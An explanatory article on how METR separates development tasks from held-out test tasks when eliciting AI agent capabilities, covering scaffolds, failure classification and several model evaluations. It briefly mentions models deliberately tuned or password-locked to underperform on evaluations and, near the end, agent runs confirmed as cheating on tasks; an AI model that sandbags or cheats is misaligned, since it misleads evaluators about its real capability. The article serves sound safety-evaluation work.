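# METR's split between development tasks and held-out tasks in capability elicitation

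## Why METR tunes an agent on one set of tasks and scores it on another

METR (pronounced "meter", for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit research organisation. It examines leading AI agents to judge how likely the companies building them are to lose control of them. Its research has mostly measured what agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. This work continues in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated public models on capabilities relevant to speeding up AI research. Donations fund METR, and it takes no money from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

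Before METR reports a score for a model, its evaluators work on the software and prompts around the model to bring out what it can do. This work, called elicitation, can also include fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small, chosen dataset. The evaluators do it on one group of tasks, the development set (or dev set), where they look at the agent's failures and try to fix them. The reported score comes from a second group, the held-out test set, which they keep out of the tuning. The drawback is that tasks in the dev set can't count toward the result, and tasks that take a skilled person hours are expensive to build and check.

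### What a scaffold does

A language model takes in text and produces text. To run a program or open a file, it needs other software, called an agent scaffold. Suppose the task is to repair a broken web server. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with the task and a description of the available tools. The model replies with, for example, a shell command. The scaffold finds the command in the reply, runs it on a machine, adds the output to the record so far and sends the longer record back to the model. This repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) defines a scaffold as the prompts, tools and control logic that let a language model carry out such tasks.

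A post by METR (2026) on measuring agents with commercial coding tools describes four scaffolds, which range from very plain to fairly elaborate. ReAct is a bare loop in which the model acts, looks at the result, and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice before every action, several more propose actions in parallel, and others rate the proposals. Only the top-rated action runs. OpenAI's Codex is a simple loop with a better file editor. Anthropic's Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but it can start helper agents to search code or plan. Codex and Claude Code also have much longer prompts, which include instructions to keep a to-do list.

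The same model can therefore do well or badly for reasons that have little to do with the model. If a command prints a hundred thousand lines and the scaffold passes them all on, the task description may no longer fit in the model's context window. METR (2024) ran into this problem when it tried a public implementation of ReAct in its study of post-training enhancements. The agent performed very poorly until METR added its own handling of long outputs and timeouts. Even then, that agent and the open-source AutoGPT both did noticeably worse than METR's most basic scaffold using the same model, and METR concluded that it is easy to worsen performance by accident.

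The same model can score very differently in different scaffolds. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in a standard harness (a near-synonym for scaffold) and 99.9% in another on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments. The standard harness let the model carry forward notes it chose to keep, while the other preserved its reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations.

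Switching scaffolds can also make almost no difference. METR compared scaffolds by 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. To check whether a difference might be due to chance, it recomputed the horizons on many random resamplings of the data. For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamplings, about what chance would produce. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. METR's preliminary measurements also suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so the best scaffold may depend on the model.

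Smaller changes can also affect scores, at least for some models. METR (2026) moved its time-horizon measurements from its in-house platform, Vivaria, to the open-source framework Inspect, and found that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on Vivaria across the original tasks. METR took this as reasonable evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to scaffold and prompting, though the estimated horizons barely differed between platforms on its newer task suite. An evaluator can find out whether the scaffold matters for a new model only by trying several.

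### The risk of too low a score

An evaluator who skips this work will tend to underestimate what the model can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes this error well, though it deserves some caution because it is a developer's account of its own product. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored low in the benchmark's official harness. Its scores tripled, without retraining, in a harness that retained its reasoning and compressed long conversations.

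Underestimating a model's capabilities is the dangerous error in a safety evaluation, because a developer or a government may conclude from a low score that the model needs no special precautions. It is also the error that evaluations make by default. In its example protocol for evaluating autonomous capabilities, METR points out that developers usually fine-tune their models to be helpful assistants, which prepares them poorly for working alone through a long task on a large token budget.

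In its March 2024 elicitation guidelines, METR aims to measure what someone could reach with a model "with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", rather than the model exactly as its developer ships it. METR gives three reasons for this choice.

- **Someone may modify the model.** The developer may release its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a thief may take them, or an employee may alter them. Whoever holds the weights can fine-tune away a habit of refusing certain requests, for instance, and METR expects that to take little effort.
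- **Users will try many approaches.** Even if the weights are perfectly secure, a widely deployed model meets a great many people with their own prompts and tools. It is hard to put a ceiling on what the cleverest of them will get out of it.
- **The developer may have tuned the model to fail.** An outside evaluator may worry that the developer has adjusted the model so that it fails the specific tasks in the evaluation and keeps most of the underlying capability. Active elicitation makes this kind of gaming harder.

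The first two reasons seem solid for any model that will leave the laboratory or might be stolen from it. The third has a hole in it, which METR's protocol acknowledges. A developer who wants a low score doesn't need to know the test tasks at all. It can simply leave the model unprepared for autonomous work, and elicitation corrects for that. Elicitation would not correct for training aimed at the exact test tasks, because evaluators tune the agent toward a whole range of tasks and avoid targeting those particular ones. METR thought this case narrow enough that it did not make secret test tasks a high priority as a defence against developers. (Keeping tasks secret from the developer is a separate matter from keeping them out of the evaluators' own tuning, and it is the latter that the dev/test split is for.)

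The protocol's working criterion for sufficient elicitation is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's performance on the test tasks. This leaves a lot to judgment. When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation according to them, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### The risk of too high a score

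So the evaluators should tune hard, but on different tasks from the ones that produce the score. Suppose they used the same tasks. They read through a failed run, notice that the agent never opened a certain log file, and add a line to the prompt telling it to look there. On the next attempt, the agent passes. The score has gone up, but the agent is no better at any task without that log file. This is overfitting, where tuning raises the score on the tasks used for tuning but the improvement does not carry over to new ones. A few dozen sensible-looking fixes, each aimed at a particular failure, are enough to cause it, even if nobody cheats.

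*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) found that many agent benchmarks had no held-out test set, which allows developers to take shortcuts, deliberately or not, that work only on the tasks in the dataset. According to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), other researchers found that one of the scaffolds supplied with τ-bench, which simulates customer service, loads worked examples that overlap with the benchmark's test tasks. They excluded that scaffold from their analysis.

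Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have had the same problem. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) discloses in an appendix that the scaffold was developed on tasks that partly overlapped with the scored ones, so the results might be too high. The paper argues that a large error was unlikely because the developers had avoided task-specific improvements and, informally, the agents seemed no better on familiar tasks than on new ones, except for browsing tasks. It also argues that the agents failed most of the tasks, so an overestimate could not have hidden a danger. That last argument was good in 2023, but it gets weaker as agents start to pass. The paper says it would be better to develop the scaffold on different tasks from the final ones, especially with fine-tuning.

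This kind of split is standard in machine learning, where practitioners commonly divide their data into three parts. A learning algorithm adjusts the model to fit the training set. Practitioners then compare versions of the model on a validation set to decide which settings to use or when to stop training. Choosing the version that scores best on the validation set makes its score there inflated, so they measure it again on a test set that played no part in any decision. METR's dev set corresponds to the validation set. If evaluators want to do a lot of tuning, or to fine-tune the model, METR recommends adding a set of train tasks so that they don't overfit to the dev set either. The main difference is that in agent evaluation the fitting is often done by a person who reads transcripts and rewrites prompts, and people can overfit too.

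Because the tasks are split, evaluators can read every failed run on the dev set and try one scaffold after another. The line about the log file will still raise the dev score, but it won't help on test tasks that have no such file, so it won't inflate the reported score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how evaluators currently choose among ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code, Codex and other scaffolds on a small dev set, make small repairs there, and then run the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger test set.

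### An illustration with ten scaffolds

Rewriting prompts is an obvious way to overfit, but choosing the best of several scaffolds can also cause overfitting, even if nobody edits any of them. The numbers that follow are made up for illustration.

Take ten scaffolds that are all equally good: with a given model, each has a true success rate of 40%. An evaluator runs each of them once on 77 tasks, and we treat all the results as independent. Luck will spread the ten scores out around 40%. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that spread, is

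√(0.4 × 0.6 / 77) ≈ 0.056, or about 5.6 percentage points.

The evaluator then reports the highest of the ten scores. For ten independent draws from a bell curve, the largest lies on average about 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The expected score of the winner is therefore

40% + 1.54 × 5.6 ≈ 48.6%.

The scaffolds are identical in quality, so the evaluator has not found a better one, but the reported success rate is more than eight points too high. The error grows as the evaluator tries more scaffolds. The top scorer would average about 43% with two scaffolds and about 53% with fifty.

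Now suppose the evaluator picks the winning scaffold on separate dev tasks and runs only that scaffold on the 77 test tasks. It still won by luck, but luck on the dev tasks doesn't raise its test score, so the expected test score is 40%. A single result may easily be 35% or 45%, because the standard error is as large as before, but the selection no longer biases it upward.

Treating the results as independent usually exaggerates the effect. In practice, all ten scaffolds are run on the same 77 tasks. If the batch is hard, all ten scores drop together, and this shared luck doesn't affect which scaffold is chosen. If the errors of any two scaffolds have a correlation of 0.5, the expected overstatement falls from 8.6 points to about 6.1, and at 0.9 it is about 2.7. Real scaffolds also differ in quality, and when one is clearly the best, it is chosen mostly because of its quality.

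Running each task several times also helps by averaging out the luck of individual runs, but it can't correct for a scaffold that happens to suit the particular tasks in the suite, because that scaffold will do well on them every time. Such a fit seems to be common. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), an analysis of results from several agent benchmarks, found that changing the scaffold can alter which tasks an agent solves without improving its overall score. It estimated an 84% probability that this task-by-task variation is larger between scaffolds than between models.

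*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports a small experiment on τ-bench that illustrates the noise in real data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was tested in four scaffolds on the same 15 tasks, and its scores ranged from 0.533 to 0.733, a difference of three tasks. When one of the top-scoring scaffolds was rerun with nothing changed, it scored 0.867 instead of 0.733, a difference of two tasks. With so few tasks and one run of each scaffold, the best of the four scores could be due in large part to chance.

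If evaluators use the test results to improve the scaffold and then rerun the same tasks, those tasks become development tasks, and their scores are biased upward again. METR's guidelines still allow evaluators to fix some failures at this stage, such as crashes and refusals, where the same fix would work on almost any task.

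## How the procedure works, from tuning to the reported score

METR laid out the procedure in two documents. The elicitation guidelines of March 2024 cover the tuning and the handling of failures, and the example protocol covers the tasks, the scoring and what a developer might do with the result. METR labelled the package version 0.1 and called it a "beta". It wanted a procedure that a small team could finish in about a month on a budget of a few million dollars.

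### Choosing the tasks

METR suggests using the public part of its task suite for development and the non-public part for testing. The tasks range from questions that take a person a minute or two to projects that take a month or more, such as finding a vulnerability in a network and writing a worm to exploit it. Testing on unpublished tasks also makes it less likely that the model saw the solutions in training.

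METR expects the team to build more tasks in addition to the public ones, for two reasons. With only a few tasks, an apparent improvement could easily be luck, such as when a new prompt raises the agent's successes from 5 to 7 on a dozen dev tasks. The team also needs tasks for the separate train set, so that it can still use the dev set to check whether a fix carries over to other tasks.

METR also hoped to choose train and dev tasks that differ from each other about as much as the test suite differs from the real world. The drop in score from train to dev would then give a rough idea of how much to discount the test score. In version 0.1, this was only a plan for later.

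### Basic elicitation

The evaluators begin with improvements that almost any agent needs. METR asks for at least some fine-tuning in following instructions, using tools and working independently. The scaffold must let the model reason in writing before it acts, run commands and see their output, and keep going when the record of a long task no longer fits in the context window. METR published some baseline agents but expected AI companies to have much better ones. If a new model is noticeably worse than its predecessors at basic skills such as following instructions, the evaluators have more work to do before they test it.

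A team with several fine-tuned versions or scaffolds should use the one that performs best. It can run them all and pick the best, or run a few and justify the choice, for instance by their results on a relevant benchmark. It should make the choice on the dev set, for the reason shown in the ten-scaffold example.

### Spurious, real and tradeoff failures

After this, the evaluators read the failed runs and sort the failures by how easily more elicitation would remove them.

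A spurious failure can greatly affect the score but has little to do with what the model is capable of. A bug fix, a small change to the scaffold or a little training data would remove it, and the same fix would work on almost any task. METR's examples include agent code that accidentally cuts off the task instructions, an ethical refusal, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of its token budget left. Not knowing today's date also counts, because one line in every prompt would supply it. Many spurious failures look like effects of training as a chat assistant, such as when the model does part of the task and suggests that somebody else finish it, or waits for a confirmation that never comes.

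A real failure has no obvious fix. For example, the model gets a tricky technical concept wrong or fails to use information from earlier in its context. METR rightly puts "real" in quotation marks, because the cause may be a limit of the model or an inadequate scaffold, and a better scaffold would take a lot of work to find or build.

A tradeoff failure is easy to fix on one kind of task, but the fix may hurt performance on another. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens before it finishes. Telling it to check less would help on that task but cause mistakes on others.

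Some failures are harder to classify. If an agent nearly always underestimates how many tokens an approach will use, a standing reminder might correct it, so the failure looks spurious. If it guesses too low on some tasks and too high on others, METR calls the failure real. METR counts all bugs as spurious, and a browsing tool that can't display an important part of some web page seems to have one. But the fix would be extra code for that one page, which could easily overfit, so METR treats this case as a tradeoff. The failure of the agent that never opened a certain log file would be real, because no general advice in the prompt for all tasks would make up for the missing hint.

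METR gives some rules of thumb for recognising a spurious bad habit. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct the mistake. It should be possible to train GPT-4 to identify examples with high accuracy. The mistake should also keep turning up, mostly in the same direction.

### The tuning loop and when to stop

The evaluators run the agent on the dev tasks, find the most important causes of failure, address them and run the agent again. They fix every spurious failure or patch over it by correcting the mistake by hand in an individual run. For tradeoffs, they train the model or improve the scaffold while trying not to overfit to the dev tasks. For real failures, METR asks only for a good-faith attempt at a fix.

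They can stop when they have handled all the spurious failures and have also done one of the following:

- addressed all the major types of failure
- addressed the top five causes of failure and found that new types emerge once these are fixed.

In an invented example, an agent fails 30 dev runs. In 12 it refuses the task, in 6 it formats its commands wrongly, in 5 it runs out of tokens because it checks too much, and in 4 it misunderstands a statistical method. The last 3 are real failures with different causes. A little fine-tuning stops the refusals, and a clearer prompt fixes the formatting. The evaluators try several reminders about the token budget and keep the one that works best across the dev tasks. They also give the model more room to reason about statistics, but this doesn't help. They have now addressed every major type of failure and may stop, even though the agent still can't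 do the statistics.

During this loop, the evaluators can also choose to patch over a certain type of tradeoff instead of looking for a proper fix, and they then do the same on the test set. METR's step-by-step instructions even allow this for a type of real failure. The evaluators should choose at this stage, before they see the test results, because afterward they could pick whichever treatment gave the score they wanted.

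### What evaluators may correct at test time

The agent now runs on the test tasks. METR recommends a token budget worth at least twice the cost of the human labour each task would require. Identical agents can perform very differently on repeated runs, so one pass through the tasks may not be enough. If a developer has to be 95% confident that its model is below some danger threshold, but the confidence interval still includes the threshold, it can either treat the model as above the threshold or keep rerunning all the tasks until the interval falls below it, with a statistical correction for stopping early.

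Under METR's guidelines, the evaluators then read the failed test runs and classify those failures too, whereas an ordinary machine learning test would already be over. A failure stands unless it is spurious or of a type they had already decided to patch over. In those cases, they can fix the cause and rerun the task, correct the mistake and let the agent continue from that point, or count the run as a success.

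This leaves the test set much less separate from tuning than usual. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a best-practice document from NAAIMES, an international network for AI measurement whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. By contrast, it recommends an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, a tuning set with 70–80% of the items and an evaluation set with the remaining 20–30%. Evaluators use the evaluation set only for the final result and shouldn't look at it during tuning. However, the document mainly covers question-answering tests, and for agents it refers readers to other work, including METR's protocol.

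METR's more permissive approach is defensible as long as the evaluators stick to fixes that would work on almost any task. Repairing a prompt that cut off the instructions, for example, gives the agent no information specific to the test tasks. With this approach, they also don't have to find every possible refusal or crash in advance. The British AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* addresses similar concerns with a checklist that covers both avoiding data leakage and fixing "egregious failures".

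The procedure's weak point is the classification of failures as spurious or real. METR acknowledges that the score will be too high if evaluators treat real failures as spurious, and may be too low if they make the opposite mistake. It may also be too low because some easily fixed limitations never show up as a specific failure. For example, a technique that made the model reason slightly better at every step would not correspond to any one mistake in a transcript.

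Successes can also be spurious, such as when a bug in the scoring code accepts a wrong answer. METR sets stricter conditions for correcting these, since a developer who wants a low score could declare many successes invalid. Evaluators should change and rerun a task only if the code clearly departs from the task's specification, or if people who repeat the task find it significantly easier than the original human baseline. If they suspect that the model has memorised a solution, they need specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotations from an existing solution, rather than just a surprisingly high score.

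### A ledger of 20 test runs

To see how much the classification can matter, take 20 imaginary test runs that all carry the same weight.

| Outcome | Runs | Successes if this row and those above count | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 8 | 8 | 40% |
| Spurious failure | 5 | 13 | 65% |
| Tradeoff failure | 2 | 15 | 75% |
| Real failure | 5 | remain failures | – |

The raw score is 8/20, or 40%. If the evaluators count the spurious failures as successes, it rises to (8 + 5)/20, or 65%. If they had also decided during tuning to patch over these tradeoffs, and they count those runs as successes too, it rises to 75%. The model and transcripts are the same in all three cases, and each disputed label changes the score by five percentage points.

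Counting every spurious failure as a success can overstate the score, because an agent that gets past a refusal may still get the task wrong. When METR later patched one type of mistake in ten failed GPT-4o runs, the agent succeeded in four of them. At that rate, two of the five spurious failures in the ledger would become successes and the score would be 50%. Ten runs with a single type of mistake are weak evidence, but they are a good reason to rerun or continue a failed run instead of counting it as a success.

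The percentage isn't yet the final score in METR's protocol. METR sorts the tasks into levels according to how long they take a person. Level 0 covers tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, level 1 covers 4 to 16 minutes, and so on, with each level four times as long as the one before. The evaluators average the success rates within each level and add up these averages to get a total, L. They then convert L into a horizon in hours:

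H = 4^L / 60.

In one of METR's examples, an agent has success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on the first five levels and 0 on the other two, so L is 3.34 and H is about 1.7 hours. This calculation is older than the 50% time horizon that METR now reports.

Because L is an exponent, corrections at test time can change the result a lot. If they raised the success rate by 25 percentage points on each of three levels, L would rise by 0.75 and the horizon would be 4^0.75 ≈ 2.8 times as long. The example agent's horizon would rise from 1.7 hours to about 4.8. METR suggested a one-hour horizon as a very conservative limit, below which a model was unlikely to pose a substantial (more than 0.1%) risk of catastrophe. A model could easily fall on either side of such a limit depending on how the evaluators classified its failures.

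### Checks for overfitting and gaming

A dev score well above the test score is a warning sign that the evaluators may have fitted the agent too closely to the dev tasks, especially if the agent also fails in different ways on the two sets. The dev tasks could also be easier, or the model may have seen public tasks in training. METR suggests also running a somewhat less fitted agent to find out whether overfitting is doing any harm.

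Say the tuned agent scores 70% on the dev set and 40% on the test set. If an earlier version of the agent scores 50% on the test set, the later tuning has probably made the agent worse at new tasks, in which case 40% underestimates what the model can do. If the earlier version scores 35%, the tuning seems to have helped, but by much less than you would expect from the dev score. With a small test set, either difference could be noise. Even when the test tasks are separate, then, overfitting to the dev set can lower the reported score.

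Success rates should also be close to 100% on the easiest tasks and fall toward zero on the hardest. An agent that often fails easy tasks probably needs more elicitation, while occasional successes on very hard tasks may be lucky guesses. METR would also be surprised by an agent that scored 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated runs of the same task. Such scores might mean that the instructions are ambiguous or that the agent is crashing.

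Evaluators have some discretion over which runs to exclude or repeat, but under METR's rule they shouldn't use it to lower the total score. In the ledger, a team could drop three of the eight successes as invalid, which would leave 5 successes in 17 runs, or 29%. METR regards a significantly lower score after such changes as evidence of gaming. The rule protects against a developer who wants its model to look harmless, but it doesn't prevent evaluators from being too quick to call failures spurious, so somebody else has to check their classifications.

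As part of third-party review, the reviewer reads the transcripts of the test runs and checks that every failed run has a summary of what went wrong. The failures that remain should be real failures or tradeoffs, and the evaluators should have a good reason why each one remains. The reason can be that the failure never appeared on the dev set, that they tried to fix it and couldn't, that their fix didn't carry over to the test tasks, or that they had already dealt with the five biggest causes of failure and this wasn't one of them.

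This takes a lot of reading. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a study in which nine models each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts, many longer than 10,000 words. When there are too many transcripts for people to read, NAAIMES suggests scanning them with language models and checking the scanners against human judgments on a representative sample.

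METR also recommends trying the whole procedure on a reference model such as GPT-4 to see whether the score is reasonable. A more adversarial option is to use a password-locked model, which behaves as if it were less capable until it receives a password.

### The closing test

At the end, the evaluators write a report that explains why the agent fell short on each imperfect test run and discusses any warning signs. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they have used is sufficient. (A safety margin is an allowance added to the measured score for capability that later elicitation may unlock.)

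The first declaration applies the protocol's criterion that no other team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the test result. The word "predictably" makes this much easier to satisfy. METR points out that if another team tried 100 different strategies, one of them might produce large gains within a week. Evaluators can't rule that out, and they only have to declare that no known approach would predictably produce a large improvement. Unfortunately, a team that knows less about elicitation can make this declaration more easily. METR's remedy is to check the declarations afterwards, ideally by having another team try to beat the score and by comparing the projected capabilities with what agents later achieve.

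METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way. It also had not confirmed by experiment that the three classes of failure are natural groups, or that they respond to elicitation as it expected. The ledger's rise from 40% to 65% depends on that expected response, because it assumes that a little more work would turn all five spurious failures into successes.

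## How METR has used the split in its evaluations

### How much METR's tuning added on held-out tasks

In March 2024, the same month it published its elicitation guidelines, METR also published an experiment on how much extra elicitation can add to a score. METR wanted a rough idea of how large a safety margin should be. The experiment had two stages, to separate OpenAI's work on GPT-4 from METR's own.

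In the first stage, METR kept its simplest scaffold and tried three versions of GPT-4 in it: the pretrained base model, the initial release and the June 2023 update. Differences between these versions should come from OpenAI's post-training, which turns a base model into a usable assistant. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo because it probably had a different base model. In the second stage, METR kept the June 2023 model and tried it in three scaffolds more elaborate than the first, roughly in the order it had built them over the previous year. One used OpenAI's own format for chat and tool calls. The next added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. The last generated eight possible actions at every step and ran the one rated highest by a reward model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

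All the agents attempted the same 195 tasks from 12 task families. METR had not developed or trained its agents on any of these tasks, and it excluded some candidate tasks because they didn't meet this condition.

The raw model succeeded on 5% of the tasks (±2 points) and the June 2023 model on 30% (±6) in the same scaffold. After about a year of scaffolding work, METR's best scaffold raised the June 2023 model's success rate to 38% (±6), but this increase was not statistically significant. OpenAI's post-training made about as much difference as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model for following instructions and basic agency before they test it. It also concluded, more tentatively, that dramatic gains are hard to find after competent fine-tuning, although it still expected substantial room for improvement.

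Because the tasks were held out, overfitting to them can't explain the eight points. But METR didn't report how much the same scaffolds gained on the development tasks, so we can't tell how much of that gain failed to carry over to the held-out tasks.

METR also used an agent's results to choose some of the held-out tasks. For some task families, it first ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo on a few tasks and included the family only if the agent sometimes succeeded. This probably exaggerates the differences between agents of about that strength. METR may also have overestimated the gain from post-training, because it spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model.

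Other limits suggest that larger gains are possible. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's interface, without access to the weights, and it skipped some obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. Question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the task set by weight, compared with 2% for cybersecurity and 1% for AI research. OpenAI may have optimised less for dangerous work than for answering questions, so improvements in dangerous work could be easier to find.

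### Classifying GPT-4o's failures

METR's evaluation of GPT-4o later in 2024 applied the three classes of failure to real transcripts. A simple agent attempted 77 tasks from 30 families, ten times each, and did about as well as people given 30 minutes per task, though the error bars were large. METR doesn't mention separate development tasks in its description of the scaffold and elicitation. This matters less than it would elsewhere, because METR used nearly the same scaffold for every model and did only limited elicitation, so there was little tuning that could have overfitted.

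Trained annotators identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classified 78 of these mistakes as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs. It also sorted them into 17 types. The most common were bad reasoning (43), bad plans (25), answers submitted too early (18), bad code (15) and misread observations (12).

Classifying these failures required a lot of judgment. Submitting an answer too early is a typical spurious failure, but even if all 18 of those failures were spurious, along with all 39 failures of the twelve rarer types, they would account for only 57 of the 78 spurious failures. At least 21 must have been bad reasoning, bad plans, bad code or misread observations, which look more like limits of the model. METR may have been right that a general fix would work on them, but another team could reasonably have classified many of them as real failures.

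METR then tested whether removing one kind of mistake would help. It chose ten failed runs, from five tasks, in which the agent had jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning didn't support. This mistake seemed easy to detect, since even the weaker GPT-4 Turbo recognised it in all 20 cases it was tested on. The evaluators rewound each run to the mistake, sampled several new actions and continued with the first one that didn't repeat it. They did this again whenever the mistake came back.

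Four of the ten runs then succeeded. In three of the six that still failed, the agent repeated nearly the same action until it ran out of tokens, which may be another spurious failure that appeared only after the evaluators patched the first. The result is very uncertain. Four successes in ten independent runs would give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74% for the true success rate, but these runs came from only five tasks, which METR chose because it expected spurious failures there. Some of the runs might also have succeeded on an ordinary retry.

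METR didn't add these hypothetical successes to GPT-4o's score. It said it knew of no simple intervention, meaning one taking a few hours, that would substantially improve performance. That is compatible with half the failures being spurious if the fixes would take days of fine-tuning. But the evaluation still stopped well short of the guidelines, under which the evaluators should have handled every spurious failure. METR called the report informal and presented it as an illustration of some of the methodology.

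### Fitting the scaffold to reasoning models

OpenAI's o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. In its preliminary evaluation, METR found that neither outperformed the best public model it had already evaluated, but it couldn't confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities.

Part of the difficulty was that o1-preview and o1 were poor agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the 50% time horizon, reports that they seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback from their environment. METR ran most of the other models in a basic scaffold called Modular, but used a scaffold called Duet for o1-preview and one called Triframe for o1. With Triframe, o1 had a time horizon of about 39 minutes.

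Using a different scaffold for each model could easily have introduced overfitting. Kwa and colleagues explain that METR developed the scaffolds on a held-out dev set to reduce this risk. None of the dev set's tasks came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which supplied most of the paper's longer test tasks.

Even with its own scaffold, o1 may not have been close to its best performance. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 of its failed runs, and in 16 the agent had abandoned the task too early by submitting nonsense or a solution it hadn't checked. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, an unchecked answer would count as a spurious failure if the agent still had plenty of tokens. Kwa and colleagues don't classify failures this way, and they note that o1 was failing on harder tasks than GPT-4 had. Still, more elicitation might have fixed failures of this sort.

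METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results*, from March 2025, gives the clearest example of the split. R1 is a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. To improve the scaffold, METR generally used only a few informative tasks from a development suite of seven task families. The held-out test suite had 69 tasks from 27 families, plus the seven tasks of RE-Bench, a set of difficult AI research problems.

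METR started from a version of Triframe in which R1 proposed six commands at each step, only three of them based on its plan, and rated each one twice. METR made three changes to suit R1:

- R1 had no built-in support for calling tools, so METR told it to write its commands in marked blocks of code.
- When R1 wrote several commands in one response, the scaffold ran only the first and discarded everything after it.
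- The scaffold left R1's long chains of thought out of the history that it sent back to the model.

METR found that these changes improved R1's performance on the development suite. It also used development tasks to choose the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. DeepSeek recommended a value between 0.5 and 0.7, but METR found no significant difference between 0.6 and 1.0 and used 1.0. None of these choices relies on the content of a particular task, so they had a good chance of working on new tasks. However, with so few development tasks, some of the apparent improvement may have been luck.

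On the test suite, R1 had a 50% time horizon of about 35 minutes, slightly better than o1-preview and much worse than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To keep large task families from dominating the result, METR gave each task in a family of n a weight proportional to 1/√n, so a family of nine counted as much as three unrelated tasks.

The score probably understates what R1 could do. METR described its elicitation as moderate, and it noticeably improved the agent's performance on the dev set in less than a week. R1 still sometimes failed to call a tool when asked, or invented the output of a tool it hadn't called. METR thought more work on the scaffold, or basic training as an agent, might help considerably. The report gives no development scores, so readers can't make the comparison with the test result that the 2024 guidelines recommend. METR used the split only for this general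 evaluation, since it had no dev set for its separate evaluation on RE-Bench.

### The split in time-horizon measurements

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, consisting of 97 from HCAST, the seven from RE-Bench, and 66 software tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. METR developed the prompt for the short tasks on a separate development suite. The researchers also wrote these tasks before seeing how any model did on them, which avoids the selection problem in the 2024 experiment. They used no task-specific prompts or scaffolds for the longer tasks.

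To turn successes and failures into a time horizon, they fitted the following curve for each agent:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%.

We can use this formula to estimate how much overfitting would inflate the time horizon. In November 2025, METR reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which implies a β of roughly 0.82. Suppose tuning the agent on the test tasks had raised its success rate from 50% to 60% on tasks of 2 hours 42 minutes and shifted the rest of the curve by the same amount in log-odds. The 50% horizon would then be e^(0.405/0.82) ≈ 1.64 times as long, or about 4 hours 25 minutes. This ten-percentage-point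 gain is only slightly larger than the gain from luck in the example with ten equally good scaffolds.

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max doesn't mention development tasks. It refers readers to the time-horizon paper for the method, so METR presumably used that paper's development set, though it doesn't confirm this.

To check that it wasn't underestimating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR tried two other scaffolds: OpenAI's Codex and a simple one that automatically compresses long histories. Both seemed to do worse than METR's main scaffold, and the estimated time horizon with Codex was under an hour. But METR couldn't run them on exactly the same tasks, and it had spent much less time improving the compression scaffold than its main one. It also asked OpenAI whether better methods existed. OpenAI said it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, but METR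 didn't verify this.

Decisions after the test runs had a larger effect. When METR read failed runs by an earlier version of the model, it identified seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed abilities the agent didn't have. It also used a language model to look for cheating in 385 runs. The model flagged 27, and reviewers confirmed 14 as cheating, which METR counted as failures. The horizon depends on how METR treats these tasks and runs:

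| Treatment | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Cheating counts as failure, all tasks included (main result) | 2 h 42 min |
| Cheating counts as failure, seven problematic tasks removed | 3 h 28 min |
| Cheating counts as success, all tasks included | about 3 h 50 min |
| Cheating counts as success, seven problematic tasks removed | about 5 h 15 min |

The highest estimate is almost twice the lowest, even though the scaffold didn't change. METR kept the lowest as its main result and warned that removing tasks after reading only failed runs is "a highly biased procedure", because nobody had looked for tasks that were unfairly easy. This choice is stricter than the 2024 guidelines, which let evaluators correct spurious failures on the test set and include the corrections in the score.

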